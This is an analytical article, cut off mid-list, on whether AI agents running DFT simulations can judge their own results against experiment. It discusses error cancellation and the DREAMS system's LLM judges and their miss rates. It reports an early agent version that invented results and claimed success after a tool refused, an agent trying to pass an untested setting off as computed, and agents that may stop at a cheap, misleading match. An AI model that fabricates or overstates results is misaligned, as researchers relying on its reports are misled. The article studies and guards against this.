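# Can AI agents judge their own computational results against experiment?

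## What comparing a calculation with experiment can show

Chemists, materials scientists and physicists use computer simulations to predict the properties of matter, such as how far apart atoms sit in a crystal or how strongly a gas molecule sticks to a metal. Setting up such a simulation takes training, and judging its output takes more. Several research groups have now given both jobs to AI agents, which are language models that plan a task, run software, read the output and decide what to do next. Many agents finish with a self-assessment of whether the result is right.

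One way to check an agent's judgment of its own calculation is to compare the result with a laboratory measurement of the same quantity. Agreement or disagreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a bad calculation can match the measured value and a flawless one can miss it by a wide margin.

### From question to verdict

*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that computes lattice constants, among other things. A lattice constant is the edge length of a crystal's repeating cell. The user supplies one sentence naming the element and its crystal structure. A supervising agent turns the sentence into a plan and assigns the steps to worker agents. One builds a model of the crystal and writes the input files, which specify where the atoms sit and how finely the simulation program should compute. Another submits the jobs to a computing cluster and collects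 the output.

The agent uses the early runs only to choose the numerical settings. To calculate the lattice constant, it starts from a guess, stretches and squeezes the crystal by up to 5% around that guess, and computes the energy at each size. It then fits a smooth curve through the energies and finds the size with the lowest energy. That size gives the lattice constant, which the agent includes in a written report.

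Most computational agents follow some version of a loop in which they take a question, plan a calculation, write an input file, run it, read the output and reach a verdict. Every step before the verdict leaves files that another person can inspect or run again. The verdict needs a different kind of justification, which depends on what the program was computing.

### Density functional theory and its settings

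In the lattice-constant example, the program solves the equations of density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum method for molecules and solids. The exact quantum equation for many interacting electrons is too difficult to solve. *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) explains that DFT replaces the full description of all the electrons with a simpler quantity, the density of electrons at each point in space. This loses nothing in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of the part of the energy that accounts for electron exchange and correlation, so physicists have to approximate it.

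That approximation is the functional. Dozens of functionals exist, and they give different answers for the same crystal. One of the most popular for solids is PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof. Once the user has picked a functional, the mathematical problem is completely specified and has one right answer for that functional, which every correct program should find.

A calculation's accuracy depends on the program's settings. Two settings recur in the agent studies. The plane-wave cutoff limits how fine a detail the program can represent in the electrons' waves, and the k-point mesh determines how densely it samples the crystal's electron states. Finer settings take more computing time. A convergence test repeats the calculation with finer and finer settings until the answer stops changing. The agents of Wang and colleagues vary the cutoff first and then the k-point mesh. A small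 deterministic program then picks the fastest setting that gives an energy within one thousandth of an electronvolt per atom of the value from the finest setting tested.

"Stops changing" is an unreliable criterion, though. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a NASA-hosted tutorial on fluid simulations, warns against using the raw difference between two successive runs as an error estimate, because users can make that difference as small as they like by refining the grid only slightly. An agent under pressure to finish could pass a careless convergence test this way.

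Some agents instead use molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. The program repeatedly computes the force on every atom and moves all the atoms forward by a tiny time step. The model that supplies the forces corresponds to the functional in DFT. The numerical settings are the time step, the number of atoms and the length of the run. Run length is a particular problem for polymers because their long chains rearrange slowly, so a simulation can look settled well before the material would be.

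### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a program has solved the chosen equations correctly, and validation means checking whether those equations describe the real system, by comparing results with measurements. The DFT literature also uses the terms precision and accuracy. Lejaeghere and colleagues class studies of precision as verification and studies of accuracy as validation.

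Their example is silicon, one of the best-studied solids. Published PBE values for its lattice constant used to span a range of 0.05 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), similar in size to their distance from the measured value. All the calculations used the same functional, and therefore the same physics, so the spread came from the numerical shortcuts in the different programs. One published value could therefore be closer to experiment than another for reasons unrelated to silicon.

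A convergence test is a form of verification. It cannot show that PBE is the wrong functional for a material, however much the calculation is refined. Some authors use "validation" for verification too. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use it for checks of convergence and internal consistency after a calculation, which are verification in the sense used here. An agent can therefore report a result as validated when nobody has compared it with a measurement.

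### What the gap consists of

Suppose a comparison with measurement does take place and the two numbers differ. The difference is a sum of four parts:

computed value − measured value = numerical error + model error + effect of conditions left out + measurement error

Each part is itself a difference:

- Numerical error is the computed value minus the value that an exact solution of the same equations would give.
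- Model error is that exact solution minus the true value in the idealised situation that the equations describe.
- The effect of conditions left out is the true value in the idealised situation minus the true value in the laboratory.
- Measurement error is the true value in the laboratory minus the value that the instrument recorded.

The intermediate terms cancel when the four parts are added, so the equation always holds. Each part can be positive or negative, which causes problems because parts with opposite signs can offset each other.

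In *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions*, Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues (2012) compared PBE calculations with experiment for crystals of nearly all the elements up to radon. Standard DFT describes motionless atoms at absolute zero, but many of the measurements were made at room temperature, where crystals have expanded, so they corrected the measured volumes before comparing. The expansion coefficient is zero at absolute zero. If it rises steadily to a value α at room temperature T, the crystal's volume grows by a fraction αT/2, which is about 0.7% for a metal with α of 50 millionths per kelvin. They also corrected for zero-point vibration, the motion that atoms keep even at absolute zero.

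Skipping a correction of just 0.7% saves a person or an agent some work, but it can make a functional look more accurate than it is. Suppose a functional makes crystals slightly too large. Its computed volume and the uncorrected room-temperature measurement are then both larger than the crystal's actual volume at absolute zero, so the functional looks better against the raw measurement than against the corrected one.

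Measurements also contain errors, which can be large. Lejaeghere and colleagues cite scatter of up to 35% in measured values of the bulk modulus, a crystal's resistance to compression, for the rare-earth metals. If an agent's result is within 10% of one such measurement, the agreement may only reflect which measurement was chosen. The 2012 review left experimental error bars out of its statistics, so it presents its estimate of the spread in PBE's errors only as an upper limit.

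The sum has four unknown parts, and a comparison gives only their total. If the total is small, all four parts may be small, or large parts may offset one another, which is called error cancellation. In the 2012 review, Lejaeghere and colleagues guarded against this by removing a whole group of similar materials from their statistics when PBE did badly for that group. They removed even the members that agreed with experiment, because these might "behave well for the wrong reasons".

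Solid hydrogen seems to show that checking only one property can be misleading. Its molecules are held together by weak dispersion forces, which PBE does not describe properly. Relative to the review's common linear trend between computed and measured values, hydrogen's volume is off by 81%, but its bulk modulus by only 6%. Someone who checked only the bulk modulus would have thought PBE a respectable choice for hydrogen.

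A large total difference is also hard to interpret, since any of the four parts could be responsible. Only the numerical error can be estimated by computation alone, and it makes sense to estimate it before looking at the measurement.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an agent has to compute a quantity whose measured value is 1.20. The program divides space into a grid of cells, and the agent runs it three times, halving the cell size between runs. The results are 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01.

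Successive results differ by 0.12 and then by 0.03, so halving the cell size shrinks the difference fourfold. If the error is proportional to the cell size raised to some power p, then p = ln(0.12/0.03)/ln 2 = 2, and the method is second order. The agent can then estimate the result on an infinitely fine grid by Richardson extrapolation, which adds the last change divided by 2² − 1 to the result from the finest grid. This gives 1.01 + (1.01 − 1.04)/3 = 1.00.

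| Grid | Computed value | Numerical error | Computed minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1.16 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Medium | 1.04 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Fine | 1.01 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| Extrapolated | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |

The coarsest run agrees best with experiment even though it is the least converged. Its numerical error of +0.16 cancels most of the −0.20 gap that comes from the other three parts of the sum. Each refinement reduces this error, so the calculation solves its equations more accurately but agrees less well with the measurement.

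Now give the agent a tolerance, the largest difference from the measured value that still counts as agreement, and set it at 5%. The coarse run passes, at 3.3% from the measurement. The fine run fails, at about 16%. An agent that tries settings until it finds a match will stop after its first and cheapest run and report success. Each statement in its report could be true. The program ran without errors, and the result lies within 5% of experiment. But the agent has stopped at the wrong place, and a reader who sees only the final number has no way to tell. (Error cancellation also happens outside invented examples, as an agent's calculations for carbon monoxide on platinum show.)

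A better report would give the extrapolated value of 1.00, an estimate of the remaining numerical error, and the unexplained gap of 0.20. It would look like a failure next to the first report, but it would be more useful, because a scientist could see from it that the model, the conditions or the measurement needs attention and that a finer grid will not help.

Real grid studies are less neat. The NPARC Alliance's tutorial calculates the pressure recovery of a supersonic inlet on three grids and gets 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79, where theory predicts 2, and the extrapolated value is 0.9713 with an error band of about 0.1%. That band covers only numerical error, and the tutorial cautions that a result can settle on a stable value and still differ from the true physical one. The tutorial's formula gives the invented numbers a band of about 1.2% around the finest-grid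 result, far too narrow to reach 1.20.

### When programs agree with one another

An agent without an experimental measurement might compare its result with another program's. For DFT, there is good evidence about how informative such agreement is.

In their 2012 review, Lejaeghere and colleagues compared pairs of DFT programs using a single number, Δ. They computed a crystal's energy over a range of volumes with each program, lined up the lowest points of the two energy curves, and took the root-mean-square difference between the curves within 6% of the equilibrium volume. Averaged over the elemental crystals, Δ was 1.9 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom for one pair of programs and 3.3 for another. These differences between programs were about a tenth of the typical difference between calculation and experiment.

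The 2016 study extended the test to 15 programs and 40 variants of the method, on 71 elemental crystals. It took 69 developers and expert users and 18,602 calculations. Among the programs that treat every electron explicitly, Δ never exceeded 1.0 meV per atom, which corresponds to an average difference in volume of 0.38%. For copper, silver and gold, high-quality experimental data sets differed by 1.0 on the same scale, while these programs differed by an average of 0.8. The spread for silicon had shrunk from 0.05 to 0.01 ångström, although this closer agreement between programs did not make PBE describe silicon more accurately. Older approximations for the inner electrons did noticeably worse, so the close agreement applies to current software with carefully chosen settings.

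Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, went further still, with ten crystals for each of the 96 elements from hydrogen to curium. Two programs that treat all electrons agreed on the volume to within 0.1% for 93% of the 960 crystals. Most of these crystals are not stable in nature, so their volumes can't be measured. This is not a flaw in a verification study, which tests whether programs solve the same equations alike, and the paper explicitly leaves comparison with experiment aside.

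Their data also show two risks in automating such work. First, erbium in the diamond structure has two possible equilibrium volumes, far apart, and a technical setting called smearing, which spreads the electrons over nearby energy levels, determines which one has the lower energy. Two programs with the same unsuitable smearing could agree on the wrong volume. Second, the total energies in the data set work well for finding the volume of each crystal, but subtracting them to obtain formation energies, the energy released when a compound forms, can give errors as large as one electronvolt per atom. A number that has passed a strict check for one purpose may be useless for another, and an agent may take it from a database without information about what the check was for.

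Agreement between programs is therefore strong evidence about numerical error but almost no evidence about model error, because programs that use the same functional reproduce its errors.

### Three questions for every case

Before giving weight to an agent's claim that its result agrees with a reference value, a reader needs to know three things:

1. Was the reference value measured, or was it another calculation?
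2. Could the agent see the value, or know it from training, before it chose its settings?
3. Who set the tolerance, and who gave the verdict?

Wang and colleagues report lattice constants that deviate on average by 0.36%, 0.51% and 1.00% from a human expert's calculations for three families of crystal structure. Because the reference is another calculation, the test is mainly one of verification. A 1% deviation in the lattice constant changes the volume by about 3%. If the expert used the same functional, that is large compared with the differences Bosoni and colleagues found between carefully run programs.

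Lattice constants of the elements are in textbooks, so a language model's training data very probably included them. The agent even chooses its own starting value. The design limits the effect of this prior knowledge, since the final number comes from computed energies and a fitted curve. However, Wang and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the settings their agent proposes come from physical reasoning or from learned patterns. The verdict is more reliable because the researchers, rather than the agent, made the comparison with the expert.

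In Huang (2026), *Towards grounded autonomous research*, an agent read 111 published papers in computational physics, recomputed their results and compared its numbers with the printed ones, which generally came from other calculations. The agent had the whole paper in its context, including the target values, before it planned its first run. It also decided which claims fell within its scope, and it wrote a structured verdict at the end. Huang argues that in such a set-up "the judge is the physics". This seems too generous. The program does compute energies from real equations, but the agent chooses the settings knowing the target, and a match with a published calculation may not reveal an error that both calculations share.

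The tolerance deserves as much scrutiny as the reference. Huang counts how many results fall within 5% of the published value. That may be demanding for a quantity that is hard to compute, but it is lax for a lattice constant, because a 5% error in length is an error of nearly 16% in volume. Of the 63 lattice-constant claims in Huang's sample, 62 fell within 5%, and the median deviation was 0.25%, about a twentieth of the tolerance.

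## Carbon monoxide on platinum, where standard theory disagrees with experiment

Lattice constants are an easy test for an agent because PBE and similar functionals come close to the measured values. Carbon monoxide on platinum is a harder test because the same functionals predict that the molecule binds at the wrong place on the surface, and more careful calculations give the same result. An agent that uses such a functional correctly will therefore disagree with experiment, so if its result agrees, it has probably made a mistake.

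### Where the molecule sits

The surface, Pt(111), is the most densely packed face of a platinum crystal. A carbon monoxide (CO) molecule stands on it with the carbon end down. It can sit on top of one platinum atom, on a bridge between two, or in the hollow between three. A hollow is called hcp if there is an atom directly below it in the second layer, and fcc if there isn't.

*The CO/Pt(111) Puzzle* (Feibelman, Hammer and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the measurements. An electron-diffraction experiment at 160 kelvin found about 88% of the molecules on top of atoms and 12% on bridges, plus or minus five percentage points. The frequency of the CO vibration depends on the site, and infrared spectra contained no line from a hollow. The spectra also implied that the top site is more stable than the bridge by about 0.06 electronvolts (eV). Microscope images taken at 4 kelvin showed molecules at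 two sites, which researchers identified as top and bridge by simulating such images.

To compare sites, a program calculates the adsorption energy, which measures how strongly the molecule sticks:

E_ads = E(slab with CO) − E(clean slab) − E(CO alone)

The slab is a stack of a few platinum layers with empty space above it. A negative adsorption energy means that the molecule binds, and the site with the most negative value is the most stable. The puzzle concerns the difference between two sites:

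ΔE = E_ads(top) − E_ads(hollow)

A positive ΔE means that the hollow is more stable. The experiments require a negative one.

Feibelman and colleagues ran independently written programs in several laboratories, and every program gave a positive ΔE. With one CO molecule for every four surface atoms (quarter coverage), ΔE was 0.13 to 0.24 eV for functionals of the generalised gradient approximation (GGA), the family that includes PBE, and about 0.4 eV for the older and simpler local density approximation (LDA). They refined the numerical settings until the results had clearly converged, estimated the effects of zero-point motion and entropy, and looked for magnetism and surface defects, but the discrepancy remained. Gil, Clotet and colleagues, in *Site preference of CO chemisorbed on Pt(1 1 1)*, then found the hollow site more stable with every functional they tried, on both small clusters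 of atoms and repeating slabs. Most of the gap between calculation and measurement must therefore be model error.

### Worse calculations that agreed better

Several DFT studies published before 2001 had found the top site, matching experiment. One of them used a platinum film only two layers thick and favored the top site by 0.24 eV. Feibelman and colleagues suspect that these studies described the electrons too coarsely or used too small a piece of platinum. If so, numerical error offset the model error and made the answer look right, so nobody had an obvious reason to check it.

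Grinberg, Yourdshahyan and Rappe, in *CO on Pt(111) puzzle; A possible solution*, showed the same effect under controlled conditions by varying the pseudopotential, a smoothed stand-in for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons. In a molecule as short as CO, the smoothed regions of the two atoms can overlap, which adds an error. The hollow was more stable by 0.082 eV with the smallest regions, which give the most accurate pseudopotentials, but by only 0.007 eV with the largest. The 0.007 eV result is closer to experiment, so someone who judged these calculations by their agreement with experiment would have picked the least accurate one.

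They also traced the functional's error to the hollow site. The measured strength of adsorption at quarter coverage is 1.68 ± 0.12 eV, and their calculation gave 1.73 eV for the top site, well within the error bar. For the hollow site it gave 1.81 eV. No one has measured the adsorption strength there directly, because CO does not settle in the hollow, but it can be at most about 1.63 eV, so the calculation overestimates it by at least 0.18 eV.

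This means that the adsorption energy alone is a poor test. An agent that found the hollow most stable and compared its 1.81 eV with the measured 1.68 eV would be off by 8%, and a tolerance of 10% would let the result through. Something like this happens in published work by people. In *First Principles Reactive Flux Theory for Surface Reactions* (2025), a DFT calculation places CO in the fcc hollow with an adsorption energy of 1.42 eV, and the text notes good agreement with a measured 1.4 eV. The energy matches, but the molecule is at the wrong site. (The choice of measurement matters too, since the measured energy falls from about 1.9 eV on a nearly empty surface to 1.2 eV at half coverage.)

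Grinberg and colleagues trace the error to how GGA functionals treat chemical bonds. Moving CO from the top site to the hollow weakens the bond between carbon and oxygen and replaces one carbon–platinum bond with three. The functional describes these bonds with different accuracy, so its errors do not cancel when one kind of bond replaces another. They found a similar error in a reaction without any metal, the formation of formaldehyde from CO and hydrogen, for which they calculated an energy of 0.55 eV, against a measured 0.30 eV.

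Other methods agree better with experiment. *Self-consistent convolutional density functional approximations* (2023) reports quantum Monte Carlo calculations that clearly favour the top site on platinum. Quantum Monte Carlo takes much more computation but treats the electrons' interactions more directly. Copper has the same problem. In *Correlation-consistent Gaussian basis sets for copper solids from material-constrained atomic optimization* (2026), PBE favours the hollow site by 0.12 to 0.14 eV. The random phase approximation, which takes more computation than PBE, favours the top site by 0.10 to 0.12 eV in five of six treatments of the inner electrons and by 0.01 eV in the sixth. *Quantum Many-Body Simulations of Catalytic Metal Surfaces* (2025) gives a quantum Monte Carlo benchmark for copper that favours the top site by about 0.40 eV. An agent that only adjusts the settings of a PBE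 calculation will therefore not resolve the disagreement with experiment.

### How DREAMS checks its own work

Wang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and the Max Planck Institute for Sustainable Materials, gave the platinum problem to DREAMS. In the 2026 version of the system, the supervisor and its workers run on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate judges, which accept or reject steps, run on a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8.

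The group added the judges after bad experiences with an early version of the system that lacked them. According to the University of Michigan's web page *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, that version invented final results and intermediate values, did arithmetic without a tool, reused outdated numbers, and reported success after a tool had refused.

The checks depend on a provenance record. Whenever a tool produces a result, DREAMS stores it under a permanent identifier, together with the settings, the agent's reason for each setting and the sources of the values. The agent can add entries but can't change old ones. To reuse a number it has to cite the identifier, so the entries form a chain from the final answer back to the first input. Four checks use this record:

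1. Fixed rules, written as ordinary program code, confirm that the cited source exists and contains the number the agent supplied.
2. A judge looks at each setting separately and decides whether the agent's reason for it makes sense in the study at hand.
3. For calculations that combine several results, a judge looks at all the settings together. It asks whether they contradict one another and whether the results are comparable.
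4. When the agent submits a report, a judge follows every claimed number back through the record and examines the settings along the way.

The first three act before a tool runs, and a failure prevents it from running. The judges are more lenient with exploratory runs than with calculations that support a final claim.

This scheme has gaps. Human experts list the sensitive settings, which need a cited source, and the checks do not add to that list. The supervisor can override a warning but not a failure. If the checking software breaks down, the run continues unchecked. Most importantly, none of the four checks compares anything with a measurement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guard "does not establish the physical correctness of a result".

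### Three rounds of tests

The task was to find the energy difference, at quarter coverage, between the most stable arrangement of CO in the fcc hollow and the most stable arrangement on top of a platinum atom. The supervisor drew up a 22-step plan that ended with calculations for three orientations of the molecule at each site. It then revised the plan repeatedly.

In the first round, the agent varied the plane-wave cutoff from 40 to 80 rydbergs (a unit of energy). The result was still changing at the top of that range, so the tool that selects converged settings did not recommend one. The agent then tried to have an untested setting accepted as a computed result, but the checks blocked it. The supervisor postponed the report and continued with 80 rydbergs as a provisional value, which was allowed for exploration. But when the agent reported on the slab-thickness test, the judge warned that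 nobody had shown 80 rydbergs to be enough.

For the second round, the agent extended the range to 100 rydbergs and settled on 95. It had to repeat the k-point and slab-thickness tests, because an energy difference means little if the energies were calculated with different settings. Some calculations failed to converge. A helper agent read their files and proposed remedies, and the worker rejected those that would have made the results incomparable. The judge issued another warning when the agent applied new convergence controls to the slabs with CO but not to the clean ones. The supervisor overrode the warning, arguing that these controls affect how the program reaches the answer, not the answer itself. That argument is reasonable, and a human expert might also make it.

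The agent then ran the production calculations and submitted its final report. The report judge, which saw the whole chain of work, rejected it because the agent had never tested whether 12 ångström of empty space above the slab was enough. The judge conceded that this distance was physically reasonable. An earlier judge, built on the same model and the same rules, had accepted the setting because the agent had used it consistently.

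So the agent ran a third round, with gaps from 10 to 18 ångström. All the results were within 0.002 eV of the result for the widest gap, and 12 ångström was off by only 0.0013 eV. Because of the rejection, it took an extra test and a second set of production calculations to establish that the original setting had been fine. The extra work was useful because the claim that 12 ångström was enough had been only a guess until the test was run.

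The final report passed. For PBE, Wang and colleagues give a ΔE of 0.1078 eV for the agent's calculation and 0.108 eV for a human expert's. For LDA, the figures are 0.318 and 0.320 eV. Published values range from 0.10 to 0.24 eV for PBE and from 0.32 to 0.45 eV for LDA. Because published values vary so much, a match this close suggests that the agent and the expert made similar choices, but it doesn't show that ΔE is known to a fraction of a percent.

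### The right number from a faulty run

Wang and colleagues also ran DREAMS without its checks and gave the same problem to two other agent systems, MDCrow and ChemGraph. All four set-ups used the same language model. MDCrow and ChemGraph had the same DFT tools as DREAMS but not its shared memory. The researchers divided the job into 26 essential steps and counted how many each set-up attempted and how many it got right.

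| System | Steps attempted | Steps succeeded | Error against the expert's value | Spread between runs | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDCrow | 39% | 23% | no result | no result | not given |
| ChemGraph | 73% | 46% | 389% | 0.390 eV | 3.0 million |
| DREAMS without checks | 100% | 81% | 0.2% | 0.001 eV | 1.8 million |
| DREAMS with checks | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.001 eV | 23.9 million |

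Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and they determine the cost. The figures are averages over at least three runs, which is very few. MDCrow lost track of the task and misused its tools. ChemGraph repeated calculations and overwrote its own files. Both systems differ from DREAMS in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered. The last two rows are easier to interpret because only the checks changed.

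Without checks, DREAMS came within 0.2% of the expert's value even though a fifth of the essential steps had failed. The failures were in the tests of slab thickness and empty space, where the calculations had not converged and the agent continued with settings it judged reasonable. Wang and colleagues attribute the close match to errors that partly cancelled among the slab, the molecule and the two combined.

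The formula for ΔE makes this less surprising. Subtracting one adsorption energy from the other gives

ΔE = [E(top) − E(slab) − E(CO)] − [E(hollow) − E(slab) − E(CO)] = E(top) − E(hollow)

where E(top) and E(hollow) are the energies of the slab with CO at each site. If both adsorption energies use the same clean slab and the same isolated molecule, those two terms drop out. Suppose the clean-slab energy is wrong by 0.1 eV. Each adsorption energy is then wrong by 0.1 eV as well, but ΔE does not change at all. A slab that is too thin also affects both sites in a similar way, so part of that error cancels too. The benchmark asked for a quantity that forgives the very mistakes the agent made. Had the question been how strongly CO sticks to platinum, which is what a laboratory measures, the same run could have given a poor answer.

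A percentage error this small also means little. The expert's value has three decimal places, and 0.2% of it is 0.0002 eV, too small to show in the last digit. The spread between runs is several times larger. The drop in error from 0.2% to 0.1% is therefore no evidence that the checks made the answer more accurate, though they did give more reason to believe it.

The score has changed over time. On an earlier project page, Wang and colleagues credited DREAMS, then without these checks, with 100% of its steps at the same 0.2% error. The other two systems also had higher success rates there, at 29% and 57%. All three percentages suggest that the list of steps later grew from 21 to 26 and that no system succeeded at the five additions, though the researchers do not explain the change. If so, the same result counted as a complete success until the researchers added the structural tests to the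 list. The errors and spreads are identical in the two accounts, but the older one names an earlier language model, so it is unclear whether the researchers ran the comparison again.

With checking, the full system used about 13 times as many input tokens as the unchecked one and, on the platinum problem, 32 times as many output tokens. In one representative run, the number of calls to a language model rose from 207 to 1,977. The judges accounted for only about a third of the input. Most of the rest came from the agent, which had to consult the shared memory more often and redo work that the judges had rejected. Wang and colleagues suggest using the unchecked mode for quick exploration and the full one for claims that others will rely on.

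### How often the judges are wrong

The researchers tested the judges on 145 scenarios taken from real runs. According to the University of Michigan, 62 were legitimate tool calls and 83 had one deliberate defect, such as the wrong kind of source or a vague justification. Five models judged every scenario three times, and the majority decided. A warning counted as catching a defect.

| Judge model | Defects missed (of 83) | False alarms (of 62) |
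|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (used in DREAMS) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |

The web page gives only these ranges for Claude Sonnet 5. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the worst of the five, with 15 errors, but the paper gives a worst total of 17.

The judge that DREAMS uses missed 6% of the defects and flagged 3% of the legitimate calls. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same scenarios to tune the rules. They kept a wording change only if it fixed its target cases without breaking others. When a judge's verdict didn't match a scenario, they read the case by hand and often concluded that the scenario was wrong. This is a sensible way to develop rules, but a fair estimate of the error rate would need new cases.

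All five models, like the model that does the work, also come from Anthropic, whose AI for Science programme helped to fund the project. Models from one developer may miss the same errors, and a majority vote among them would not catch those. Wang and colleagues call for tests with other model families. The defects they list concern settings, sources and justifications, so even a judge with a perfect score might not flag a functional that predicts the wrong site for the molecule.

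### The 27 crystals again

In the benchmark of 27 elemental crystals, all four systems solved the one case they shared, lithium, with the same error of 0.55%. A comparison with experiment can therefore be misleading even when everything goes smoothly, because such an easy problem cannot distinguish a careful agent from a careless one.

For each of the 27 crystals, Wang and colleagues list the measured lattice constant next to the expert's PBE value and the agent's. The agent's value is closer to the measured one than the expert's for 25 crystals, all except vanadium and iron. Its average deviation from experiment is about 0.8%, compared with 1.2% for the expert.

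The agent and the expert both used PBE, which has one right answer for each crystal, so wherever their values differ, at least one of them has a numerical error or a different treatment of the inner electrons. For silicon they are 0.037 ångström apart, several times the spread of 0.01 ångström that Lejaeghere and colleagues found among carefully run programs. The expert's values are mostly larger than the measured ones, so if the errors are the agent's, they happen to bring its values closer to experiment by making the computed crystals smaller. An agent that graded itself against experiment would mistake these errors for greater accuracy.

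### An expert match that contradicts the laboratory

With its checks on, DREAMS passed every test that the researchers set for the platinum problem. All the essential steps succeeded, the record was complete, and the result matched the expert's. But that result puts CO in the hollow site, where experiments at low coverage do not find it. The run went well as a test of verification, but the reference was another calculation, as it was for the lattice constants.

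Testing against a calculation instead of an experiment is legitimate as long as the reader knows which was used. *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose MachineLearning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis* (2026) tests fast machine-learned substitutes for DFT this way. It counts a model as accurate if it ranks the adsorption sites in the same order as PBE, and notes that this order differs from experiment.

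The prompt contained no target value, and the researchers again made the comparison themselves after the run. The answer may still have been in the model's training data, since the puzzle has been in the literature since 2001 and the result PBE gives is well known.

Wang and colleagues then tested how much the answer depends on the functional. DREAMS used BEEF-vdW, a functional that comes with an ensemble of slightly altered versions of itself. The program evaluates ΔE with each of 2,000 versions, and the spread of the results serves as an error bar. The agent's average was 0.12 eV in favour of the hollow, with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, and the expert's was 0.13 eV with the same standard deviation. Both averages are more than ten standard deviations from zero, where the two sites would be equally stable.

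(The sign is inconsistent in the paper. Its table of results and its ensemble figure define the difference in the same way, top minus hollow, but the table gives positive numbers and the figure negative ones. Under that definition, the figure's −0.12 eV would mean that the top site is more stable. The text says the opposite in both places, so this looks like a slip.)

The ensemble favors the hollow site over the top site by 0.12 ± 0.01 eV. If the top site is really more stable than the bridge by 0.06 eV, as experiment indicates, and the hollow is no better than the bridge, then the ensemble's average is wrong by at least 0.18 eV, or 18 of its own standard deviations. The error bar is so narrow because all 2,000 versions in the ensemble belong to one family of functionals and share its faults. It may be too narrow even within the wider GGA family. Using the same program, Feibelman and colleagues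 got 0.24 eV with PBE and 0.16 eV with its close relative RPBE, a difference eight times the ensemble's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues rightly conclude from their numbers that GGA functionals alone are unlikely to reproduce the experiment, but a reader who saw only "0.12 ± 0.01 eV" could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

After the run, the researchers analysed how many electrons move from the platinum to the molecule. Their analysis explains why PBE favours the hollow, but it may well be a description of PBE's mistake. In the hollow, CO gains 0.15 to 0.18 electrons more than on top, and the bond between carbon and oxygen becomes longer, which fits a well-known account of why CO binds to metals. On the project page, Wang and colleagues present this as a check that DREAMS had reached "the right answer for the right physical reason". But the electrons flow into an empty orbital of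 CO, and *CO adsorption on Cu(111) and Cu(001) surfaces* describes raising the energy of that same orbital to correct the false preference for the hollow on copper.

It is less clear what DREAMS would do if a user gave it the measured site preference as a target. Under its instructions, the supervisor should respond to a surprising result by looking for possible causes and testing them one at a time, until the result falls within the user's margin of error or no candidates remain. It should check the calculation's settings first and physical assumptions last. On this problem, the settings that bring PBE closer to experiment are bad ones, such as a slab that is too thin. The convergence checks would probably reject them. Giving the system the experimental target would be a much harder test than asking it to match an expert, but the benchmark did not include it, because the agent's task ended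 with the computed number and never mentioned experiment.

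## An agent that explains why computed and measured band gaps differ

Unlike DREAMS, the agent XDFT (eXplainable DFT) starts from the measured value. It takes a material whose computed and measured properties disagree and searches for the physical reason. In *Discovering physical mechanisms from experiment-simulation mismatches*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on materials that standard DFT predicts to be metals but experiments show to be semiconductors.

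### Why DFT underestimates band gaps

Electrons in a solid can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In a semiconductor, electrons fill the lower bands, and a range without any states separates them from the empty bands above. The width of that range is the band gap. A metal conducts well because it has no gap, so its electrons can move into empty states with almost no extra energy.

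The exact definition uses total energies. If E(N) is the energy of a crystal with N electrons, then

gap = [E(N − 1) − E(N)] − [E(N) − E(N + 1)]

The first bracket is the energy needed to remove an electron, and the second is the energy gained by adding one. Most DFT studies instead take the gap to be the energy difference between the highest filled and lowest empty levels of fictitious, non-interacting electrons, which a DFT program uses to find the electron density. Even with the exact functional, this difference would not equal the true gap, because it lacks a contribution that appears when an electron is added to the crystal. According to *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (2025), treating this difference as the true gap leads to a systematic underestimate.

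If the true gap is small, the computed gap can vanish, and the program predicts a metal. PBE makes this more likely in compounds of transition metals and rare earths, because it spreads electrons over several atoms when they should stay close to one. The set-up can also produce a false metal, for example if it ignores the material's magnetic order or uses the wrong crystal structure. Finer numerical settings do not remove such a disagreement, just as they do not for carbon monoxide on platinum.

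More computationally demanding functionals reduce the error in computed band gaps but don't eliminate it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) describes a test of functionals against the measured gaps of 472 non-magnetic solids. The most accurate, HSE06, was still off by 0.53 eV on average. An agent inherits the functional's error. In *AGAPI-Agents* (2025), an agent looked up the gaps of 54 materials in a DFT database and passed them on unchanged. The average error against experiment was 0.495 eV, all of it from the functional.

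Many experiments measure the band gap by shining light on the material, which lifts an electron and leaves a positively charged hole behind. Because the two attract each other, absorption starts at an energy somewhat below the full gap. *Exchange-Correlation Functionals in 2D Materials* (2025) notes that this difference is usually smaller than the functional's error.

### How XDFT searches for a cause

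XDFT has a library of possible causes for the mismatch, 41 in its first version. Each is stored as a card that pairs a physical claim with a calculation to test it. For example, the claim might be that the standard calculation left out antiferromagnetic order, in which the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions. The test is then to repeat the calculation with that order included. The tests on other cards use a different crystal structure or add a Hubbard U, an energy penalty that keeps electrons from crowding into the same orbitals of an atom.

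A search has up to ten rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The Reasoner, a language model, receives the mismatch and the current ranking of the cards and picks one.
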